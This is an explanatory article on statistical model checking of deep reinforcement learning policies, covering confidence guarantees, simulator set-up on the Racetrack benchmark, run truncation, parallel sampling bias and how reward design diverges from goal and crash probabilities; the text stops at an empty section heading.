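# Statistical model checking of deep reinforcement learning policies

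## Background: estimating a policy's success probability by simulation

Statistical model checking (SMC) estimates the probability that a random process behaves in a specified way. An analyst simulates the process many times, counts the runs that show the behaviour, and reports the fraction with an error bound and a confidence level. The method dates from the early 2000s. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) cites case studies in hardware, biology and cybersecurity.

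Systems trained by deep reinforcement learning need this kind of estimate. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually adjusts its choices to collect more reward. "Deep" means that a neural network with several layers makes the choices. When training ends, the developer has a network and a curve of average rewards, but neither gives the probability of a particular failure, such as the network driving a car into a wall. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) proposed estimating that probability by running the trained network in a simulated environment and applying SMC to the outcomes. The method is named after the paper and abbreviated DSMC.

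### From a decision problem to a Markov chain

The standard model of a task that involves both choice and chance is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a start state $s_0$ and a transition function $T$. For each state $s$ and each action $a$ available in $s$, $T(s,a)$ is a probability distribution over the next state. The Markov assumption is that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects what happens next.

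In this example, a car approaches an icy bend along two stretches of road. The state includes which stretch the car is on and whether it is fast, slow or stopped. The car starts fast. On each stretch, the driver can brake or hold speed. Braking lowers the speed by one level with probability 0.8; with probability 0.2, the wheels slip and the speed doesn't change. A slow car always gets round the bend to the goal. A fast car crashes at the bend with probability 0.5 and otherwise reaches the goal. A stopped car stays where it is.

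The probability of a crash depends on the driver, so it is undefined until we specify one. A driver who never brakes crashes half the time. A driver who brakes whenever the car is fast crashes only if the wheels slip twice and the car then fails to make the bend, which has probability $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.02$.

A policy is the rule that picks the action, a function $\pi$ from states to actions. Once somebody fixes the policy, no choices remain. From state $s$ the next state follows the distribution $T(s, \pi(s))$, and the whole thing is a purely random process, the *induced Markov chain*. In that chain the crash has one definite probability, and so does every other event of interest. Here are three policies for the icy bend:

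| Policy | Reaches goal | Crashes | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake when fast, hold when slow | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Hold on the first stretch, brake on the second | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brake in every state | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

The driver who always brakes is exactly as safe as the first driver, but usually stops before the bend without crashing or reaching the goal. The probabilities of reaching the goal and of crashing therefore need not sum to one.

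The method is the same in principle when the policy is a neural network. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, treat the network as an oracle that the simulator queries at every step, passing in the state and getting back an action. The weights must stay fixed during the check because each further training step slightly changes the function, which changes the Markov chain and possibly the crash probability. A network with internal memory also induces a Markov chain, but the chain's states are whole histories instead of single situations.

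### Runs as coin tosses

A reader can work out the probabilities for the icy bend by hand, but this is usually impossible for a realistic environment, so the analyst simulates. A run is one simulated execution that begins in a start state and ends at the goal, a failure or a step limit. A property is a precise condition that each run either satisfies or violates. Gros and colleagues check two properties for their driving policies, "eventually crashed" and "not crashed until reaching the goal".

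It helps to write the property as a function $\varphi$ that gives a run the value 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, as Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, do. Run number $i$ then yields a result $X_i$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is the unknown probability of the property in the induced chain. So $n$ independent runs are $n$ tosses of a coin with unknown bias $p$, and the natural estimate is the fraction of ones:

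$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i .$$

A run may involve thousands of network calls and a state with hundreds of variables, but the method records only a 1 if the policy succeeds or a 0 if it fails. This reduces the problem to estimating a proportion, which statisticians have studied for about a century. The estimation problem does not depend on the size of the network or the number of states.

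For the runs to be independent, each needs its own random numbers. If an analyst accidentally reuses the same random seed, all $n$ runs will be identical. The value of $p$ also depends on how the runs start. In the icy bend example, the car always starts fast on the first stretch. Zarei and colleagues instead drew a simulated car's start position and speed from a bell curve, so their $p$ is an average over many starts, some easy and some hopeless. A different curve would have given a different $p$ for the same network.

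### The guarantee, and what 95% confidence means

The estimate will almost never equal $p$ exactly. What SMC offers is a limit on how often it misses badly. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, state the guarantee in the form that is now usual:

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

The probability that the estimate differs from $p$ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta$. The analyst chooses both the error bound $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which sets the confidence level $1-\delta$. Gros and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ in their 2022 study, so an estimate of 0.974 would give a 95% confidence interval from 0.964 to 0.984.

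The probability in the formula refers to variation in $\hat p$, which would change with a fresh batch of runs, while $p$ is a fixed number. Suppose a hundred analysts each check the first policy for the icy bend, whose true goal probability is 0.98. On average, at least 95 of them will report an interval that contains 0.98. One of the others might get an estimate of 0.966 and report an interval from 0.956 to 0.976, which misses the true value, and that analyst couldn't tell from the data.

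The 95% therefore describes the procedure and does not carry over to any single interval it produces. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call confusing the two the "fundamental confidence fallacy" and illustrate it with a deliberately silly procedure. It takes two measurements of some quantity and reports the interval containing all real numbers if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. Half of the intervals contain the true value, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone looking at a particular result knows whether it is right. The intervals in SMC are far more sensible, but the definition of confidence is the same. Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory in the 1930s, asked whether one could give the stated probability to an interval already computed, and replied that the answer was "obviously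 in the negative". In his interpretation, somebody who acts on such intervals as if they were true will be wrong in at most a fraction $\delta$ of cases over the long run, which is useful for a certifier who passes or rejects many policies.

An analyst who wants to say "there is a 95% chance that $p$ lies in this interval" needs a Bayesian interval, which requires a prior distribution, an assumption about which values of $p$ were plausible before any runs. Confidence intervals do not require a prior, but they do require other assumptions. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that the 95% holds only if everything used to compute the interval is correct. For a simulated policy, this includes the assumption that the runs are independent. The simulator does not have to be realistic, because $p$ is defined as a probability inside the simulated environment, so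 an interval can be narrow and valid even if the simulator is inaccurate.

Training in statistics does not reliably prevent these misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology instructors, and found widespread errors in every group. Results about policies are also easy to misread because they contain two probabilities. In "The policy reaches the goal with probability 0.90, at 95% confidence", the 0.90 (give or take $\varepsilon$) describes the policy and the 95% describes the checking procedure, so raising the confidence to 99% does not make the policy any safer.

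The guarantee must also hold for every possible $p$. A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true value over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Budde and colleagues call a statistical method *sound* if its coverage is at least $1-\delta$ for every $p$. Several textbook intervals reach the stated level only on average over all values of $p$, and fall short for some of them. Average coverage is not enough here, because the analyst is checking one policy with one $p$ and does not know beforehand whether coverage falls short at that value.

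### Why simulate at all

The first advantage of simulation is that it uses little memory. A simulator needs a description of the environment, the current state and a running count of successes, but not a list of all the states. Hérault and colleagues' tool stores a single run at a time. They compared it with PRISM, an exhaustive checker that computes probabilities numerically from all the reachable states of a model. Their test case was a randomised protocol for diners who share forks around a table. With 3 diners the model has 770 states, and PRISM took 0.4 seconds while sampling took 35. With 25 diners the model has about $10^{24}$ states, which PRISM can hold in a compressed form, but PRISM took 2,470 seconds and sampling took 531. From 30 diners on, PRISM ran out of the machine's 512 megabytes of memory, while sampling finished even the 100-diner case in a little over two hours.

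The hardware is old, but this pattern is why people use SMC. However, the comparison is too favorable to sampling in one respect, because the property to check was that somebody eventually eats with probability 1, and sampling with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ cannot distinguish 1 from 0.995.

The second advantage is specific to neural policies. Gros and colleagues write that the networks "merely need to be called not analyzed". The simulator gives the network a state and reads off an action, so the method works for any architecture and training method. In their 2022 experiments, a call took between 1 and 4 milliseconds. Runs are also independent, so more processors allow more runs in the same time. The drawbacks are that rare events require very many runs and that the estimate is always subject to $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

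Two other kinds of methods, exhaustive checking and network verification, give stronger guarantees about different things. Exhaustive checking has no sampling error. For example, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes a method that builds only the part of the MDP that a trained policy can reach and checks it with the model checker Storm. The number of states in that part limits the method. Network verification looks at single decisions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where a verifier tries to prove that the network never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading within some margin of noise. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of samples can do. But it doesn't cover what happens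 after the decision, and the survey points out that a policy can be robust at every single step and still fail through errors that add up. In the icy bend example, a proof that the network always brakes when the car is fast would hold for both the first and third policies in the table, although the third reaches the goal about a third as often. The proof would also not account for the 2% of crashes, since those come from the ice and not from a wrong decision.

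### Origins

SMC began with two approaches. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons tested whether a property holds with at least a required probability $\theta$. Their procedure draws runs until there is enough evidence to answer yes or no, with a separate limit on the probability of each kind of error. It does not try to distinguish between values of $p$ very close to $\theta$, and it only requires a system that can generate sample runs. Hérault and colleagues instead estimated $p$ to within $\varepsilon$, using a number of runs known in advance. Lassaigne and Peyronnet (2008) date their work on such approximation schemes to 2001, so the two approaches are about equally old. Analysts still use both, to test a policy against a threshold or to estimate its probability of success, and the two tasks require different statistical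 methods.

*Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) used the phrase "statistical model checking" for deployed systems, where an analyst can collect recordings but cannot start new runs. Work on neural policies uses "black box" more narrowly, for the network alone. The environment is a model that the analyst can restart at will.

More than one group extended statistical model checking to neural networks in 2020. In April, Zarei and colleagues presented statistical checks of three neural controllers, two of them trained by reinforcement learning. One of the three moved a simulated two-legged robot, and they checked whether the robot would walk a given distance within five seconds without falling, tilting too far or drifting sideways. Its network had layers of 400 neurons, which made it too large for the exhaustive tools they considered.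 Two months later, Timo Gros, Holger Hermanns, Jörg Hoffmann, Michaela Klauck and Marcel Steinmetz presented DSMC, with experiments on Racetrack, a driving game on a grid.

DSMC was therefore not the first use of SMC on a neural controller, and the abstract of the 2020 paper calls it "a straightforward extension of statistical model checking". The paper kept the existing statistics and added the link between a trained network and a formal MDP. Many earlier SMC tools resolved the open choices in an MDP uniformly at random, which on Racetrack yields goal probabilities below 0.1 nearly everywhere. When the network makes the choices, the result describes a policy that somebody might actually use. Because the environment is a formal model, an analyst can also remove the network and, on models of moderate size, compute exhaustively how well the best possible policy would do.

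The 2022 journal study added full technical details and a large scaling experiment, with models of up to almost 150 million states and 158,377 hours of processing time. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) note that the approach needs no access to the network's internals, but its main practical requirement is a formal model of the task that a computer can execute.

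## Connecting the policy to a simulated environment

Before computing any statistics, the analyst needs a simulator that produces independent runs of the right Markov chain. Mistakes at this stage rarely cause an error message. The simulator still produces runs and the formula still gives an interval, but for a different policy or task than the analyst intended.

### The Racetrack model

Racetrack began as a game in which players draw a track on squared paper and steer a car from the start line to the goal line without hitting a wall. Gros and colleagues use a version with one car, on three maps that AI researchers have shared since the 1990s. The Barto-big map measures 30 by 33 cells.

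The state consists of the car's cell $(x,y)$, its velocity $(d_x,d_y)$ in cells per step, and two yes-or-no variables that record whether it has crashed and whether it has reached the goal. At each step the driver chooses an acceleration $(a_x,a_y)$. Each component is −1, 0 or 1, which makes nine actions. The new velocity and position are

$$d'_x = d_x + a_x,\quad d'_y = d_y + a_y,\qquad x' = x + d'_x,\quad y' = y + d'_y .$$

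The road is slippery, so the acceleration fails with probability 0.2, in which case the car keeps its old velocity. A car at (5,2) with velocity (1,3) that chooses the acceleration (0,−1) therefore lands on (6,4) with probability 0.8 and on (6,5) with probability 0.2.

After each move, the model checks the path between the two cells. The car crashes if it leaves the grid or if its path crosses a wall cell, and it reaches the goal if the path meets a goal cell first. To determine which cells the path crosses, the model takes the larger of $|d_x|$ and $|d_y|$, places that many points along the straight line, and rounds each to the nearest cell. For the move from (5,2) to (6,5), it checks (5,3), (6,4) and (6,5). Earlier versions of Racetrack always used the horizontal speed as the number of points. That speed is 1 here, so they would check only (6,5), and the car could jump over a wall at (6,4).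 The same network would therefore have a lower crash probability under the earlier rule.

### The network and the sampling loop

The network receives 15 whole numbers: the position (2), the velocity (2), the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions (8), the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal (2), and the sum of those two distances (1). It has two hidden layers of 64 units and nine outputs, one per acceleration, with fewer than 6,000 weights in total. Gros and colleagues trained it by deep Q-learning, so each output estimates the expected return (the average sum of discounted rewards) from taking the corresponding action. The policy picks the action with the highest output. Eleven of the inputs follow from the position and the map, so the choice depends only on the state.

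One run then goes as follows:

1. Put the car in the start cell with velocity 0.
2. Compute the 15 inputs from the current state, evaluate the network, and take the acceleration with the highest output.
3. Draw a random number. With probability 0.8 apply the acceleration, and otherwise keep the old velocity. Move the car.
4. Check the path. If the car has crashed or reached the goal, end the run and record whether it satisfied the property. If not, return to step 2, unless the run has reached 10,000 steps.

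Gros and colleagues used the simulator modes, which is part of the Modest Toolset, a collection of tools for analysing probabilistic models. They added an option called Oracle, which lets an external procedure make every choice in the model. Because modes is written in C# and most training software uses Python, they exported the neural network's weights to a file and rebuilt the network inside the toolset.

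If a network is rebuilt with two inputs swapped or its actions in a different order, the simulator will run a different policy from the one that was trained. Comparing the actions that the original and rebuilt networks choose in a few hundred states can catch these mistakes before the check starts. Forgetting to attach the network may also go unnoticed, because some tools then choose actions at random, though PRISM displays a warning when this happens, according to its manual page *Statistical Model Checking*.

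Racetrack is an easy case because the model's state contains everything the network needs. A network that steers by camera images would need an extra function to turn each state into an image, which Gros and colleagues left to future work.

### Actions that the model does not allow

In many models, some actions are available only in some states. For example, a robot can open a door only if it stands next to one. The network, however, has an output for every action and can rank an unavailable one first. Gros and colleagues therefore call the network an *action oracle*, a function $\pi$ from states to actions that may return an unavailable action. They call a state $s$ *stalled* if $\pi(s) \notin A(s)$, where $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in $s$. When a run reaches a stalled state, the simulator moves it to an extra state that it can never leave.

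A stalled run never reaches the goal, so it violates "not crashed until reaching the goal". But stalling can lower the crash probability, since a stalled car cannot hit a wall later. An analyst who checks only for crashes might approve a policy that avoids them because it keeps choosing impossible actions. The analyst can also check the probability of stalling as a separate property, and counting stalls in the same runs takes almost no extra computation.

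The alternative is to take the highest-ranked action that is available. Gros and colleagues call this an easy fix but decided against it because they wanted to measure the network's quality, and they regard choosing an impossible action as a sign of low quality. Suppose a warehouse robot reaches its shelf in 90 of 100 runs and in the other 10 tries to open a door that isn't there. With stalling, the estimated goal probability is 0.90. If the robot's next-best action would have brought it to the shelf in 8 of those 10 runs, the alternative gives 0.98. The 0.90 is for the network alone, while the 0.98 is for the network combined with a filter that removes unavailable actions. If the deployed robot will have such a filter, 0.98 is the relevant estimate, and the description of the policy should include the filter.

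On Racetrack the two treatments agree, because all nine accelerations are available as long as the car is driving.

### Formal models and Gymnasium programs

The Racetrack model is written in JANI, a language for describing a system as several automata that exchange signals. One automaton moves the car and another checks for collisions. The files for different maps differ only in the array that holds the track. MoGym, a toolbox from 2022, lets a developer train a policy on a JANI model and then pass the policy to modes, so training and checking use the same environment. MoGym's interface is part of the Python library Momba, whose documentation lists one function for checking PyTorch neural networks and another for checking any Python function that maps observations to actions. An analyst can therefore also check a hand-written policy as a baseline.

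With a formal model, the analyst can start a run in any state by setting the variables, or make the road more slippery by changing one number. An exhaustive checker can read the same model file. The analyst can also use the file to find structural properties of the chain, such as the smallest transition probability, that matter for deciding when a run is over.

The drawback is that somebody has to write the formal model. Most environments in reinforcement learning research exist only as programs, including Atari games and the simulated robots of MuJoCo, a physics simulator. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that require formal models as impractical for most of these benchmarks. A smaller obstacle is that, according to Momba's documentation, the Modest Toolset is not open source and the checking functions need a special extended version of it.

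PyDSMC is a Python package that checks policies in any program with the Gymnasium interface, the standard way to connect learning algorithms to environments. It needs only two functions from the program. `reset` starts a new run and returns the first observation. `step` takes an action and returns the next observation, a reward, two flags that signal the end of a run, and optional extra information. PyDSMC records each run, applies a function for each property to the recording, and selects a statistical method for the results.

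The estimate is as valid as for a formal model, provided that the runs are independent and come from the same process. The observation doesn't need to contain the full state. In Minigrid, a family of grid puzzles, the policy sees only a section of the grid, but every run still either reaches the goal or doesn't. However, a Gymnasium program may not let the analyst start in a chosen state, and it does not expose its transition probabilities, so an exhaustive checker cannot analyze it.

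Properties also become less precise, because the analyst must recognise events from the recording. In the usage example for PyDSMC, a run counts as a crash if its last reward equals −100. This check fails if a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment, rescales rewards. The last reward of a crashed run might then be −1, and the estimated crash probability would be zero. The *Evaluation Helper* documentation for Stable-Baselines3, a widely used training library, warns that wrappers that change rewards or end runs early also change evaluation results.

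Racetrack now exists in both forms. The PyPI (Python Package Index) account that publishes PyDSMC also offers a Racetrack simulator with the Gymnasium interface. Running the same policy in both is a simple test of the whole set-up. If the two estimates differ by clearly more than sampling error, either the environments differ in some rule or the network is connected wrongly in one of them.

### Settings that change the answer

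In the Racetrack experiments, each check starts the car in one particular cell with velocity 0. Many Gymnasium environments instead draw a random start state for each run. Both are legitimate, but training environments often use random starts to help the policy learn, and an analyst can easily carry that setting over into the check. Gros and colleagues found that Racetrack training runs from random cells were shorter on average and earned higher returns, because many began close to the goal line. An analyst who reuses that environment and reports the result as the chance of completing the track will probably overstate that chance.

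In most environments, the random seed given to `reset` determines all the later randomness as well as the initial state. If `reset` is given the same seed each time so that every run starts from the same state, a deterministic policy will only repeat its first run.

During training, the program sometimes takes random actions to discover better ones, which is called exploration. If 5% of actions are random, a 20-step run contains at least one random action with probability $1-0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$, so leaving exploration on means checking a policy noticeably different from the learned one. PyDSMC's evaluation runs do not use exploration.

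The network of a stochastic policy outputs a probability for each action, and the program can either draw an action from these probabilities or always take the most likely one. Stable-Baselines3 takes the most likely action by default. In the icy bend example, consider a network that brakes with probability 0.9 when the car is fast and always holds speed when it is slow. If the program always takes the most likely action, this is the first policy in the earlier table, with a crash probability of 0.02. If it draws, the car stays fast on each stretch with probability $0.1 + 0.9\times 0.2 = 0.28$, and the crash probability is $0.28^2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.039$, almost twice as high with the same weights. The check should therefore use the same rule as the deployed system.

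If a network has internal memory, the analyst must clear it before each run. Otherwise one run influences the next, and the runs are no longer independent. Components outside the network can also carry information between runs. The PyDSMC example uses a wrapper that rescales observations by their running average and spread. Unless the analyst loads these statistics from training and freezes them, they keep changing during the check, so the wrapper scales the same observation differently in early and late runs.

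Starting a run in the middle of the track is also a problem for a policy with memory. The policy would normally reach that point with a memory of the drive so far, but it has none when the simulator places the car there directly. The result may therefore be poor evidence of how the policy behaves there in a normal run.

If eight parallel environments share a seed, 8,000 runs may contain only 1,000 different ones. The width of a confidence interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so the reported interval would be almost three times too narrow. PyDSMC's helper function avoids this by increasing the seed by one for each environment.

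Simulating runs in parallel can bias the sample towards short runs. Suppose many processes simulate runs at once and the analyst stops when the first 1,000 results arrive. The sample then omits the runs still in progress, which tend to be the long ones. On Racetrack, poorly trained policies tend to crash quickly, so this procedure would overstate their crash probability even though each run is simulated correctly.

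*UPPAAL-SMC* (2012) gives an extreme example in which a process succeeds after 100 time units with probability 0.58 and otherwise fails after one time unit. A test should accept the hypothesis that the success probability is at least 0.5, but with a naive parallel implementation, the chance of accepting it fell towards 0 as the number of cores grew. With 100 workers, each worker fails $0.42/0.58 \approx 0.72$ times on average before it begins a successful run, so about 72 failures arrive before the first success. A test that stops as soon as the evidence looks sufficient will have wrongly rejected the hypothesis by then.

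*Renewal Bias in Parallel Simulations of Absorbing Processes* (2026) compared 100, 1,000 and 5,000 simulated workers and found that larger groups reduced the random fluctuation of the estimate but left the bias unchanged. Reducing the bias requires giving each worker more time or changing the sampling procedure. The bias also matters for a check that runs for an hour and uses whatever has finished. *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* (2015) points out that results collected in a fixed time may not be independent and identically distributed, and therefore collects a fixed number of runs, however long they take.

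If the analyst knows the number of runs in advance, the remedy is to divide them equally among the workers and wait for every run to finish, as Stable-Baselines3 does. A test that decides when to stop as results come in needs a different rule. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) counts results in rounds, so that fast workers don't contribute more results than slow ones. Another valid rule is to number the runs when they start and count their results in that order, so that run 57 counts only once runs 1 to 56 have finished.

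### How a run ends

Gymnasium distinguishes *termination*, where the task is over, from *truncation*, where an outside limit, such as a maximum number of steps, cuts the run off. According to Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, versions before 0.26 used a single "done" signal for both. In a driving task, code written for those versions that counts every run ending without a crash as a success will also count runs in which the car stood still until the limit.

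The limit changes the property. "Reaches the goal without crashing first" is *unbounded*, since it allows any number of steps, while a simulation with a limit of $c$ steps can only measure whether the car gets there within $c$ steps. Let $g_c$ be the probability of reaching the goal within the limit without crashing, and $u_c$ the probability that the run is still undecided at that point. The unbounded goal probability $p$ then satisfies

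$$g_c \;\le\; p \;\le\; g_c + u_c ,$$

because at worst none of the undecided runs would have reached the goal, and at best all of them would. Suppose that of 10,000 runs 9,300 reach the goal, 500 crash and 200 are undecided. Leaving sampling error aside, $p$ lies between 0.93 and 0.95. If there are no undecided runs, the limit has made no visible difference.

The analyst can do this only if the simulator counts undecided runs separately. Discarding them is worse than counting them as failures. For the driver who always brakes at the icy bend, only 36% of runs reach the goal or crash, so discarding the rest would raise the estimated goal probability from 0.34 to $0.34/0.36 \approx 0.94$.

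Tools differ in how they handle runs that are still undecided at the step limit. PRISM has a default limit of 10,000 steps and reports an error if any run is undecided by then. MoGym's default setting treats the limit as the end of the run, so the analyst gets the bounded probability without an error. PyDSMC's example passes a limit of 1,000 steps to the environment when creating it, and changing that number changes the property being checked. On Racetrack, a car moving one cell per step could visit every cell of Barto-big ten times in 10,000 steps, so if a run is still undecided at that point, the car is almost certainly standing still or driving in circles.

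Removing the limit does not solve the problem, because some runs would never end. In a competition log for modes, the limit is described as "more of a model debugging feature" and is switched off for one benchmark. The organisers had no result for that benchmark after 28 minutes.

The start of a run can prove that the car reaches the goal, but it cannot on its own prove that the car never will, because even after a million steps without success, the next one might succeed. To rule this out, the analyst has to know that the run has entered a set of states that it can never leave and that contains no goal. If every state in such a set can reach every other, the set is a *bottom strongly connected component*. A crashed car is in a component with one state. So is a stopped car whose policy chooses the acceleration (0,0), since it stays where it is whether or not the action fails. A simulator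 with access to the model can recognise these components and end the run at once, with certainty that the car will never reach the goal.

Larger traps are harder to recognise. Budde and colleagues note that a simulator can detect them statistically, given a lower bound on the transition probabilities. On Racetrack each possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.2. If a run has left some state 50 times and always gone to states it had already visited, the chance of having missed another way out of that state is at most $0.8^{50}$, or about 1 in 70,000. But the simulator must store the states it has visited, possibly all of them, which removes sampling's advantage of low memory use. It must also reserve part of the permitted error $\delta$ for wrong decisions about traps. A Gymnasium program usually provides neither the full state nor the lower bound.

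Budde and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every trap has only one state, which is true of most models in verification benchmarks. Learned policies can violate this assumption. Gros and colleagues found that some of their policies learned to drive in circles when the penalty for crashing was too high, and a circle is a trap with many states. For such policies, choosing a bounded property from the start is simpler, such as "reaches the goal within 200 steps without crashing first", because 200 steps are enough to decide every run.

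## Choosing the measure: goal and crash probabilities or expected return

Once the simulator produces valid runs, the analyst has to decide what to compute from them. One option is expected return, which training maximises and training software reports automatically. But developers choose rewards partly to make learning work, and a policy with a higher expected return can crash more often than one with a lower return.

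### Three measures of the same runs

Let $R_k$ be the reward at step $k$ of a run that lasts $T$ steps. The discounted return of the run is

$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-1} R_k ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The expected return is the average of $G$ over all the runs that the policy can produce. Goal probability and crash probability are averages too, but of results that are only ever 0 or 1.

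For Racetrack, Gros and colleagues set a reward of 100 for reaching the goal line, a penalty $c$ of between 20 and 50 for a crash, and $\gamma = 0.99$. All other steps earn nothing, so only the last step of a run affects its return:

| How the run ends | Return | Counts towards goal probability | Counts towards crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at step $k$ | $100 \times 0.99^{k-1}$ | 1 | 0 |
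| Crash at step $k$ | $-c \times 0.99^{k-1}$ | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The return depends on both how and when a run ends, and it combines successes and crashes into one number, with $c$ setting their relative weight.

### Why training used these rewards

Gros and colleagues chose these values because they made learning effective. With larger penalties, the policies learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones they tended to crash quickly.

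A short calculation makes both results plausible. Ignore discounting, and consider a policy that reaches the goal with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes. Its expected return is $100p - c(1-p)$, while a parked car gets 0. Driving therefore beats parking only if

$$p > \frac{c}{100 + c} .$$

With a penalty of 400, the threshold is 0.8. A half-trained network is unlikely to reach the goal that often, so its expected return is higher if it stays where it is, and then it has no successes to learn from. With a penalty of 20, the threshold is 1/6, so reckless driving has a higher expected return than staying still even if four out of five runs crash into a wall.

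At $c = 50$ the threshold is 1/3. That is reasonable for training but far too lax as a safety standard, because a car that crashes in 60% of its runs would score better than one that never moves.

Rewards in research on self-driving cars have the same problem. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined nine published reward functions and compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine functions gave the higher return to the crash. The authors also calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would earn the same return. Even the strictest function would have approved a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often per kilometre as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine was written for a racing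 game, where this matters less.)

Raising the penalty may not help. In the driving experiments of *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), a collision penalty of 5 led the car to stay at its initial position. A penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that was still reasonably quick, but that policy missed the safety objective. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. This could correct how the reward weighs collisions against other outcomes, but it complicates training.

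Discounting is also mainly a training aid. Gros and colleagues used it to encourage short drives and improve learning, but acknowledge that it "does not match the overall Racetrack setup". The natural alternative is a small penalty for every step. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) tried this on Racetrack, but training converged very poorly.

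Step penalties can also change which behaviour is best. If each step costs 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that stands still forever has a return of $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$, so crashing at once for a return of −50 would be better. Conversely, *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) points out that with discounting, a policy that cycles forever has a finite total cost, which may be lower than that of the best policy that is certain to reach the goal.

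Published returns may include other training aids. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of 19 papers on self-driving added rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A policy can collect these rewards without driving any better, so an analyst has to check what the return includes before using it.

### Two policies with opposite rankings

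Suppose policy A reaches the goal in 95% of its runs, after 60 steps, and policy B reaches it in 90%, after 30 steps. All other runs crash at step 20, with a penalty of 50. The expected returns are

$$\text{A:}\quad 0.95 \times 100 \times 0.99^{59} - 0.05 \times 50 \times 0.99^{19} \approx 52.5 - 2.1 = 50.4$$

$$\text{B:}\quad 0.90 \times 100 \times 0.99^{29} - 0.10 \times 50 \times 0.99^{19} \approx 67.2 - 4.1 = 63.1$$

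B crashes twice as often as A but has a much higher return, because its extra crashes lower its return by about 2 points while its shorter drives raise it by about 15. A developer who picks the network with the highest return would deploy B.

The crash penalty alone would reverse the ranking only if it were raised above about 357. By the earlier formula, driving would then beat parking only for policies that reach the goal in at least 78% of runs, and training might never produce such a policy. The other way to reverse the ranking is to raise $\gamma$ above about 0.997.

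Discounting can be interpreted as a risk of breakdown, which helps in deciding whether a check should use it. If the car breaks down with probability 0.01 after every step, the probability that it is still running at step $k$ is $0.99^{k-1}$, which is exactly the discount. The positive part of the return, divided by 100, is therefore the probability of reaching the goal before a breakdown, 0.525 for A and 0.672 for B. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) derives this interpretation in general, treating discounting as a random deadline. If the real task has such a deadline, B may well be the better policy. The discounted return is not relevant if the car has all the time it needs, because it includes a risk of breakdown that is not part of the task.

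### When the measures agree

If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and there is no discounting, the expected return equals the probability of reaching the goal. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) states this as a standard result, and it also holds with a step limit. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) uses such a reward for Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses a slippery grid with holes. On one map, the highest possible expected return and the highest possible probability of reaching the goal within the step limit were both 0.827.

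Adding a crash penalty does not change the ranking of policies as long as every run ends at the goal or in a crash. The undiscounted return is then $(100 + c)\,p - c$, which rises with the goal probability $p$. If some runs do neither, ranking by return can differ from ranking by goal probability. With $c = 50$, a policy that reaches the goal in 60% of runs and crashes in the rest has a return of 40, while one that reaches the goal in 50% of runs and stands still in the rest has a return of 50.

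With discounting, the agreement holds only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves that, in this limit, the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps to a target state, approaches the probability of ever reaching that state. How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on how much the policies differ in speed. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.99 reverses the order of A and B, whose drives differ by 30 steps.

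The two measures can also agree when nothing guarantees it. In *Tracking the Race*, Gros and colleagues compared networks trained by reinforcement learning with networks that imitated a planner's shortest routes. The reinforcement learning networks had the highest return and the highest success rate, even though they took the most steps to reach the goal. The imitators crashed so often that their speed didn't make up for it. An analyst therefore has to compute both measures to find out whether they conflict.

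### Failures that the Racetrack learning curves missed

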